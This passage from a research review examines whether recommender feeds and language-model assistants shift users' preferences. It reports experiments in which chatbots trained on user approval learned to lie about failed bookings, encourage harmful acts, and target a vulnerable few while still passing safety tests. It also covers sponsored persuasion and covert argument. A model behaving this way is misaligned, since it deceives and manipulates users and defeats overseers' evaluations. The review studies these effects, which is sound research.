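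A second audit found that TikTok follows demand more closely on some topics than on others. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days, about an hour a day. A language model chose which videos each account would watch, like and bookmark. One set of 32 accounts at first watched only videos from one side of a single contested topic. After that phase, they also watched any cooking video they were shown.

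All the accounts followed the same rules, but their feeds differed greatly. The eight accounts assigned to US politics got 5,117 videos on it, and politics remained more common than cooking throughout. The eight assigned to a flat earth got 735 videos on that topic, those assigned to vaccines got 126, and those assigned to climate change got 6. In these three groups, cooking came to dominate. Popularity does not easily explain the difference, because hashtags on vaccines and on US politics were about equally common. TikTok may limit topics that attract misinformation. That would be a reasonable policy, but it would mean that the feed reflects the company's choices as well as the user's.

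Four more accounts watched both left-leaning and right-leaning political videos. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds began at about −0.7 and drifted to about −0.8. Pecher and colleagues note that this may reflect the news in January 2026, and that measuring long-term drift would take months. Earlier audits of TikTok found a lean to the right. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports an audit of X with 120 bots during the 2024 US election, in which right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure to people who did not follow them. Because the lean differs by platform and year, one audit is a poor guide to feeds in general.

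### A bot has no mind to change

The sceptical reading of this evidence is that feeds mostly follow demand. For political videos on YouTube since 2019, this reading has good support from studies of real people as well as bots. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that tracked people's browsing over many months. On average, viewing of radical content did not rise over time, and it closely matched what the same people read elsewhere. These results count against the view that YouTube routinely turns moderates into extremists.

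Platform records and automated test accounts provide much less evidence about whether feeds change what people want. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, describe a loop with three links, in which what people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. Automated test accounts can test the first link but not the second, because they have no preferences for a feed to change.

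The method of Hosseinmardi and colleagues separates a person's present choices from present recommendations, but not from the effect of earlier ones. Suppose researchers copied the teenager's viewing history from the year after he gave up football for chess. One bot would go on watching his chess videos, and the others would follow recommendations and probably see a more ordinary mixture. Under this method, the gap would count as his own preference for chess and the recommender would appear to moderate it, even though the feed had given him that preference.

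Real people also choose among the recommendations, whereas these bots took the top item or a random one. A sidebar of 30 videos can be moderate on average and still contain the two that a partisan viewer will click. That viewer's history therefore reflects both how partisan the recommendations are and the viewer's search for the most partisan ones, and the bots measure only the first.

A recommender with a "moderating" effect on people's politics is not necessarily neutral. Russell's mechanism requires only that some tastes be more profitable to serve than others, and the gardener who ends up with celebrity feuds would look politically moderate throughout. Hosseinmardi and colleagues checked whether recommendations led users to more popular videos and found no consistent effect, which counts against the simplest version of this worry on YouTube.

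Time is another limit. Each of Kaplan and colleagues' accounts saw at most about 600 feed videos, which Narayanan's hour-a-day TikTok user would watch in under two days. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani suggest that effects may build up over years of recurring themes, or may be small for most people and large for a few. Short-term averages would miss both. They propose experiments on real users that measure all three parts of the loop consistently, so that researchers can combine the results. When they wrote, they knew of no study that had done this for a recommender outside a simulation.

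### Amazon's barrier to exit

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used 51 million ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018 to look for a change over time. The study tested the idea that companies profit from making customers predictable, and so from making it harder for them to change their preferences.

The measure, *barrier-to-exit*, begins with a score for a reader's interest in a category during some period:

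interest = sum of (rating × relevance of the book to the category)

Relevance runs from 0 to 1. A reader who gives five stars to a thriller with relevance 1 and four stars to a crime novel with relevance 0.5 scores (5 × 1) + (4 × 0.5) = 7 for thrillers. The method then sets an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below the reader's recent average. A reader counts as having changed preference when their interest goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between, so scores of 7, 6 and 5 give a barrier of 18, while a single score of 7 gives a barrier of 7. A higher barrier is supposed to mean that the reader had to do more before the system could register the change.

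Among the 50,626 users who had changed preference by this definition, the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years, after adjusting for how many ratings each person gave during the change.

Rystrøm concedes that this is no "smoking gun". Only very active reviewers have enough ratings for the calculation, so the result does not extend to Amazon's customers in general. Ratings are also only indirect evidence about the recommender, which probably learns more from purchases and browsing. The data include few observations from the early years.

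The measure exists only for people who changed categories, so it leaves out anyone the system kept in one category. If Amazon had become so effective that the most captive readers never left, they would drop out of the data and the measured barrier might fall. The interest score is also a sum, so a reader who rates five thrillers one month and one the next appears to lose interest even if she loved them all.

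Most importantly, the data contain no recommendations. Amazon's catalogue, its customers and their reviewing habits all changed between 1998 and 2018, and any of these changes could have lengthened the path from one category to another. The study shows that researchers can look for this kind of trend in public data, but it is very weak evidence that Amazon's recommender caused one. Even if the recommender were proven to have caused the trend, it would still be unclear whether it did so because the trend was profitable.

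### When producers adapt

The bots and viewers above all drew on a catalogue that other people had made, partly with the ranking in mind. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a November commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that research has focused too much on whether feeds persuade their readers. The experiments on Meta's platforms and X found mixed effects on readers, but ranking also rewards some messages, and people who post learn from this what will spread. Over time, this alters what is available to everyone, including people whose own views don't change.

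*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model in which a platform's recommendation rule can strongly affect what creators make. If the platform shows each viewer anything from her favourite category regardless of quality, creators gain nothing from effort and quality collapses. If it sets a minimum quality, able creators do just enough to reach it and the others give up. A platform may do best by showing some viewers videos that are not worth their time, because their attention encourages creators to make better videos for keener viewers. The platform then selects a viewer's options partly to serve other people's ends, though nobody has changed her own.

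In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues give direct evidence that people who post respond to rewards. They analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, adjusting for how much people tweeted and for feedback on their other tweets. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, that user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The effect was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what worked. In experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, rewarding outrage also produced more of it. The rewards came from other users, so the study does not isolate the effect of the ranking, but ranking affects how many people see a tweet and can like it.

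Not everyone adapts what they post to what gets engagement. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, studied more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 US elections. Tweets on divisive subjects such as guns and abortion got much more engagement than tweets on health care or the economy. Candidates still wrote mostly about the issues voters cared about most, and those who gained the most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. This is partly because the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate returns to the same subject. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates hold back because they answer to voters. A full-time video creator, whose income depends on views, has less reason to do so. The study covers choice of subject, so candidates may still have adapted their tone.

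Producers can drift even when the ranking method stays the same. *CHASE* (2026) ran a simulation in which language models rewrote documents for 20 rounds to rank higher under a fixed language-model ranker. The features that ranked well became a poorer guide to quality.

Producers may also do the planning that a myopic recommender does not. A chess streamer earns more if viewers become chess enthusiasts, and can spend months making beginners' videos to encourage this. A myopic recommender will then spread whichever of these videos do well. Both the streamer and the platform earn money from the viewers' new taste, although only the streamer set out to create it. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

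The YouTube bots cannot detect these effects, and neither can the comparison of Twitter's two timelines. The bots' "moderate" recommendations came from a catalogue whose contents years of ranking had helped to influence. To detect a change in supply, researchers would have to track what producers make before and after a platform changes its ranking, preferably comparing them with similar producers on a platform that kept its ranking the same.

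## Experiments on language-model assistants

A feed selects only from what producers have made, whereas an assistant built on a language model writes its own answers, so it can both pick the options and tailor their descriptions to the person asking. If its developer trains it on users' ratings, its objective is also much like a feed's engagement score.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

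In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns in four settings when it is rewarded for the user's approval. They started with a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users, rating replies as someone with a particular background and wishes might. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the chatbot to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

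| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Booking a trip with a faulty booking tool | No mention of an error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
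| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the step |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, so the behaviour did not depend on looking far ahead. Before training, the same chatbot behaved well in almost all conversations, apart from some of those about advice, so the ratings explain most of the change. A Google model more than three times as large also became more harmful after this training.

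Users who talked through a problem or asked about politics already had the wish or opinion that the chatbot endorsed. Rewarding the chatbot for endorsing it misreads what users want, because a thumbs-up in the moment is weak evidence of what someone would want on reflection.

The booking conversations come closer to Russell's worry about machines that make people's preferences easier to satisfy. A user who decides against New York because of the weather no longer minds that the booking failed and rates the chatbot more highly. But this user still wants a pleasant trip and has only heard a reason to doubt that New York would provide one. In the smoking conversations, a user who tries smoking and enjoys it rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot influences what people do because that raises its reward, as in user tampering. But the researchers wrote the rule that the risky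 step leads to a pleasant experience, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

### Singling out susceptible users

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues reran the personal-problem setting with a population in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot could read a short description of each user's character. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible 2% and give everyone else proper advice, even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

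Testing such a chatbot on a sample of users may reveal nothing, since a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

Safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped more. But in the booking setting, the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of their trips, and the filter was worse at catching this.

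The result depends on how the simulated users give ratings, but it requires only that a small minority of real people rate the same way. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' ratings led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and programming questions. When Williams and colleagues tried rewarding their own chatbot over up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm did not increase much. It is therefore still unknown what an assistant would learn if it were trained well on rewards that span many exchanges.

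### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in a commercial product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

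The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. The company also believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But users in an A/B test seemed to like the model, and the company had no specific test for flattery, so it released the update.

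In this case, OpenAI trained a model on such ratings, and the model changed in the direction that the simulations predict. The effect of the ratings can't be isolated, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also did not report measuring whether a few days of flattery changed what anyone wanted. The flattery was conspicuous enough for OpenAI to act within days, but encouragement aimed at one user in fifty would have been much harder to notice.

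In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should reduce misreading of what people want, since they may later regret an answer they first approved of. But, as with feeds, optimizing for long-term satisfaction can also reward the system for making people easier to satisfy.

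### Options with a sponsor behind them

Operators can also instruct an assistant to favour something. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Of these studies, their experiment most resembles using a planning assistant, because each person chose one option from several.

Each reader picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models, which searched the catalogue for five matching books at a time. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. The table's last column gives the share of the books people named as promoted that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no promotion as zero.

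| Version | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, assistant promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same without labels, assistant hides its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

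Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, and putting those books first on the search page barely raised that share. The assistant's descriptions raised it by 34 points compared with neutral descriptions in the same chat. Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce the share.

The assistants praised sponsored books and tailored the praise to the reader. But readers' choices were more closely associated with how the assistants described the alternatives. The best predictor of a sponsored choice was caveats about the other books, followed by brief, flat descriptions of them. The researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally, so the link may not be causal. Still, it suggests that an assistant can shape how people compare options even when they see every option and choose freely.

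After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. When the researchers then revealed which books had sponsors, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points among people whose assistant had promoted the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had created genuine conviction.

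People may have kept the sponsored book because they hardly minded which book they got, which would explain the result equally well. The sponsored book was picked at random from five that matched the request, so on average it should have suited the reader about as well as the other four. Most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, which suggests that the choice mattered little to them.

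The experiment gives no sign that anyone's ends changed. Readers wanted a good book, and the assistant changed what they believed about the books on offer, which is a change in their circumstances. As in the feed experiments and the other studies that gave an assistant a slant, the researchers chose what to promote, so the results cannot show whether systems change people because doing so is rewarded.

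*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues tested 23 models on flights, where more money is at stake. Most recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the operator gently nudged them to. The paper also found that a short instruction from the user cut sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. These tests had no human customers, so they don't show whether people would buy what the assistants recommended.

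Advertising in real assistants has so far been more restrained. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes a common pattern of clearly labelled adverts, which ChatGPT can show below its answers and Google places around and sometimes inside its AI-written search summaries. These adverts are closer to putting sponsored books first than to arguing for them. Anthropic says it will keep Claude free of adverts.

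### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant that completes sentences also offers a very small choice, because the writer can accept or ignore each suggestion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and shifted the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

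In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and few people realised that the assistant was influencing them. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings about the bias did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did.

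Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased suggestions shifted people's opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, and that opinions shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If that is right, being free to decline every suggestion gave people little protection. The researchers explain that people who write a biased view themselves come to hold it. This would not explain a shift in people who rejected the text, so reading the suggestions may be enough to change opinions.

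An assistant can have some effect of this kind even without a deliberate slant, because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out, any writing assistant has to select which arguments and examples to offer. But these experiments concern persuasion. The writers chose phrases rather than plans, and the surveys measured opinions on public questions, which can change while a person's ends stay the same.

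### Flattering advice

Flattery from a language model can affect what people intend to do in their own lives. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got flattering advice about a conflict with someone were less willing to repair it than people who got other advice. They also rated the advice higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The flattering advice mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

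An operator that rewarded good ratings or return visits would therefore favour answers that discourage people from making up after a quarrel. This is weaker than Russell's claim, which requires the change in people to itself raise the reward. Falling out with a friend would have to bring someone back to the chatbot, perhaps because they have nobody else to talk to. The experiments show that the same answers have both effects, but not that one effect leads to the other. People may also value the friendship as much as before but now believe that the friend should apologise first.

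There is less evidence on dependence over longer periods. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some models drew on earlier conversations or on a survey about the user, and others had no personal information. People with personalised models differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. Five days is too short to tell whether such differences grow into dependence.

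### Covert and open persuasion

Language models can be very persuasive when they argue openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The models were reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for a charity. Much of their advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match a model restricted to human speed and message length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that models are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

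These results concern only persuasion, because the people in the conversations had one position to accept or reject rather than several options to compare. Persuasion is also not always harmful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes it from manipulation because it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject.

Studies of open persuasion also guarantee that the conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured what happens when the subject has to come up naturally. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the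 subject fitted. The other groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point after the covert argument, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points after the open conversation. For comparison, switching on X's algorithm moved an index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in about seven weeks.

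The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy. But the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who heard the argument because of the secret instructions, so rarity doesn't fully explain the result. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open.

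The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of open argument, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after the conversation. Most people in the covert group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier, if at all. Among those whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to raise the subject in the final 24 hours, the effect was 0.099.

Secrecy itself does not seem to have weakened the covert argument. The biased writing assistants were also covert, and their reported effect of half a point on a five-point scale matches the 0.49 points from the open conversation about basic income. Their users, however, could not avoid the subject because they had to write about it. Velez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a side experiment in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168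 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Influence seems to depend heavily on whether people are already thinking about the subject, as they are when they ask an assistant for advice on a decision.

Covert argument also had a downside for the operator. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less inclined to keep using it after the study. An assistant trained on users' approval would therefore be more likely than this chatbot to reinforce what people already think, but Velez and colleagues did not test this.

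*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far that AI persuasion is working outside experiments. This fits the small effect of the covert argument, although influence spread over millions of private conversations would be hard to detect.

### Handing over judgements and decisions

People may also ask an assistant to judge or decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude itself to classify the conversations.

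They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrub. It might distort their value judgements by pressuring them to rank economic needs above nature when they do not really hold that view. Or it might distort their actions by drafting a public comment that does not express their position.

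A single conversation seldom reveals what a person's values are. The researchers therefore measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that make such distortion possible. For value judgements, the potential is mild if the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion, moderate if the assistant becomes the user's regular judge of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically hands moral judgement over. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

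| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Most conversations with Claude are about practical matters such as programming, where the risk is tiny. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind. Typically, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a verdict. Others asked what to write to someone they were dating and sent Claude's reply word for word. Users asked for these judgements and decisions without being pushed.

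The rates of severe cases are rough estimates. Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level is a large error on a four-level scale. If Claude wrongly marked a tenth of the moderate cases of distorted belief as severe, those errors would account for more than half of the cases marked severe.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found evidence that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These people had kept their own values and could recognise that they had acted against them.

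The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement in this sample. Their method could hardly have found a lasting one, because it relies on users expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation. Someone who had fully adopted the assistant's values would have nothing to regret, just as the teenager who took up chess has no complaint about his feed. Tracking the same people over time could reveal such a change, but the study examined each conversation separately.

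Most of these users wanted a verdict or a script and accepted the one they got, so very little of this is choosing among options. It still bears on choosing, because a person needs some standard of their own to choose between plans, and people who ask an assistant what they should value may be getting that standard from the assistant too.

### What real users' ratings reward

The same study provides a partial check on the simulations of Williams and colleagues, using ratings from real users. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own. Users who appeared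 to have acted on false beliefs still gave more favourable ratings than average.

Immediate approval can therefore reward an assistant for taking over people's judgement, at least until they notice a bad result. But people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a conversation in which the assistant helped them work out their own view.

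Developers commonly train a *preference model* to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores, rather than raw ratings, as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement or decision, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers took over the user's judgement about as often as the generated answers did on average.

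This preference model thus lacked the strong bias of the simulated users, but it did not reliably correct that bias either. Picking the best of 32 answers also selects less strongly than repeated rounds of training, which could amplify a preference too small to show up in this test.

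## What the recommender case predicts for planning assistants

In both feeds and planning assistants, software fills a list and a person picks from it, but the two differ in most other respects. Some of these differences make the evidence from feeds less worrying for assistants, and others make it more worrying.

### Feeds and assistants compared

| Feature | Feed | Planning assistant | Risk to people's ends, compared with a feed |
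|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Clicks, viewing time, replies | Ratings of answers, possibly accepted plans and return visits | Similar |
| Number and speed of choices | Hundreds a day, made in seconds | A few a week, with time to think | Lower per week, higher per choice |
| Time horizon | Usually the next response | Usually one answer, though plans take months to work | Higher if developers reward later results |
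| Does the user state an aim first? | Rarely | Usually | Lower |
| Can the user check the result? | Quickly, for a single video | Quickly for a flight, slowly for a career | Higher for large plans |
| What a proposal can say | Little beyond the item and its position | Reasons, forecasts and comparisons written for one person | Higher |
| Who pays? | Mostly advertisers | Subscribers, advertisers and possibly sellers | Depends on the product |

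Planning assistants most closely resemble recommender systems in their training signal. A thumbs-up, like a click, records how someone responds in the moment, and training an assistant on whether people accept its plans would be very close to training it on clicks.

Recommender systems and planning assistants differ most in how many choices they give a person. Narayanan's hour-a-day TikTok user gets about 24,000 videos in ten weeks, while someone who asks for one plan a week gets ten and has time to think each one over. That leaves far fewer occasions for a taste to shift unnoticed. But a single plan can commit a person to much more than a video can, such as two years of evening classes.

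When people state an aim, the system doesn't have to guess it from their behaviour, but they often state aims loosely. "I want a new career" could mean more money, less boredom or a different manager, and the assistant has to guess which. OpenAI's guidelines for its models now include a section on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that uses those conversations and memories is inferring preferences from a record, as a recommender feed does.

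Developers, like users, have to wait months to learn whether a plan worked. They may therefore settle for rewarding acceptance, which they can measure immediately, as feed operators settle for engagement. Rewarding plans that work means training over a longer horizon, which can remove one harmful incentive and add another. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) identifies three effects of a longer horizon. It makes slower kinds of influence possible, and it gives influence that lowers reward at first more time to raise it later. It can also make a system account for harms that a myopic one ignores, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

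### What earns money for an assistant

ChatGPT earns money from both paying users and advertisers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use it each week, and Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports nearly 100 million paying users. OpenAI began testing adverts in February with American adults on the Free and Go tiers (OpenAI, 2026). By October, adverts were running in 83 countries for more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that advertising income was running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, though that pace may not last.

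OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to PPC Land, it made the promise in January after reports that its models might give priority to sponsored content. If OpenAI keeps the promise, the slanted descriptions that sold sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues should not appear in ChatGPT. But the company still gains when people return, because each visit is another chance to show an advert. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that people come to ChatGPT "with clear goals", such as looking for a job, but someone who finds a job has less reason to ask about jobs the following week.

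Subscriptions also reward retention, but through renewals rather than long sessions. A feed earns more from each extra minute of viewing, whereas a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however long each visit lasts.

Purchase commissions would give an assistant's owner a different incentive, to recommend expensive plans, which may or may not be the ones people find easiest to accept. With a 5% commission, a $3,000 course would earn the owner $150 and a free course at the library would earn nothing. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside a chat and charged the merchant a fee. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that it ranked products "purely on relevance to the user". But PMG (2025), a marketing agency, reports that when several merchants sold the same item, offering Instant Checkout could affect their ranking. OpenAI has since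 dropped the feature and now focuses its business tools on helping people discover companies and products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets OpenAI's agents make purchases that the user has reviewed and approved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that OpenAI takes no cut for now. The company expects that people will eventually leave purchases entirely to their agents and choose only the limits on spending, categories or time periods.

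Outsiders cannot tell how much weight OpenAI gives to return visits when it trains ChatGPT or chooses between versions of it. Training a system directly on retention is feasible. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Cai and colleagues did this for a very large short-video recommender.

OpenAI's published aims oppose this kind of influence. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. Under the Spec, the model should raise considerations the user may have missed,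 for example before they send an angry email, and then leave the decision to them.

These are good aims for a planning assistant, but it is unclear how far they determine what ChatGPT does. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. A company can also endorse the Spec's description of how a model should behave while still choosing the model version that brings more people back.

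### Ten weeks of career advice

Suppose an insurance clerk wants to become a physiotherapist and asks an assistant for one plan a week. Some plans are demanding, such as enrolling in an evening anatomy course or spending a day off at a clinic. Others are comfortable, such as reading an interview with a physiotherapist or tidying up his CV. He accepts demanding plans 30% of the time and comfortable ones 60%. Over ten weeks, he would accept an average of three plans from an assistant that offers only demanding ones, and six from an assistant that offers only comfortable ones. If each acceptance earns a reward, training will favour offering comfortable plans.

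Ten weeks with one man would give an assistant too little data to learn this. The rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests requires about 20 proposals of each kind to distinguish 30% from 60%. An assistant with 40 such users would have enough data within a week.

Suppose also that an accepted demanding plan takes the clerk five times as far towards his new career as an accepted comfortable one. If an accepted comfortable plan counts as one unit of progress, ten demanding proposals yield 15 units on average and ten comfortable ones yield 6. An assistant scored on progress would offer demanding plans, and so would one scored on the expected result given acceptance, as Drexler proposes. So far, rewarding acceptance only misreads the clerk's choices. He still wants to be a physiotherapist, but his acceptance of a plan is counted as evidence that it serves that aim.

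Accepting plans might also change his aim. Suppose each comfortable plan he accepts leaves him slightly more attached to his present life, so that with the same information and options he wants the new career a little less. Each acceptance raises his chance of accepting the next comfortable plan by 3 percentage points and lowers his chance of accepting a demanding one by 3. An assistant that offers only comfortable plans would now average 6.9 acceptances over ten weeks. By the end, his average chance of accepting a comfortable plan would be 81%, and his average chance of accepting a demanding one would be 9%. A developer who saw acceptance rise from 60% to 81% might conclude that the assistant had got better at helping him.

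The assistant would have offered the same plans if his aim had stayed fixed, since 60% is more than 30% either way. It changed his preferences, but not because doing so increased its reward.

As an example of an assistant changing someone's aim because the change increases acceptances, suppose it can also suggest joining a sailing club. The clerk accepts this only 40% of the time, but two weeks of such suggestions make him fond enough of his free evenings that he then accepts comfortable plans 85% of the time, up from 60%. Two weeks of sailing suggestions followed by eight of comfortable plans yield 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.85 = 7.6 acceptances, compared with 6 from suggesting comfortable plans for all ten weeks. A myopic assistant never suggests sailing. An assistant that plans over the ten weeks does, but only because the clerk's aim changes. If he still accepted comfortable plans 60% of the time,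 starting with sailing would yield only 5.6 acceptances.

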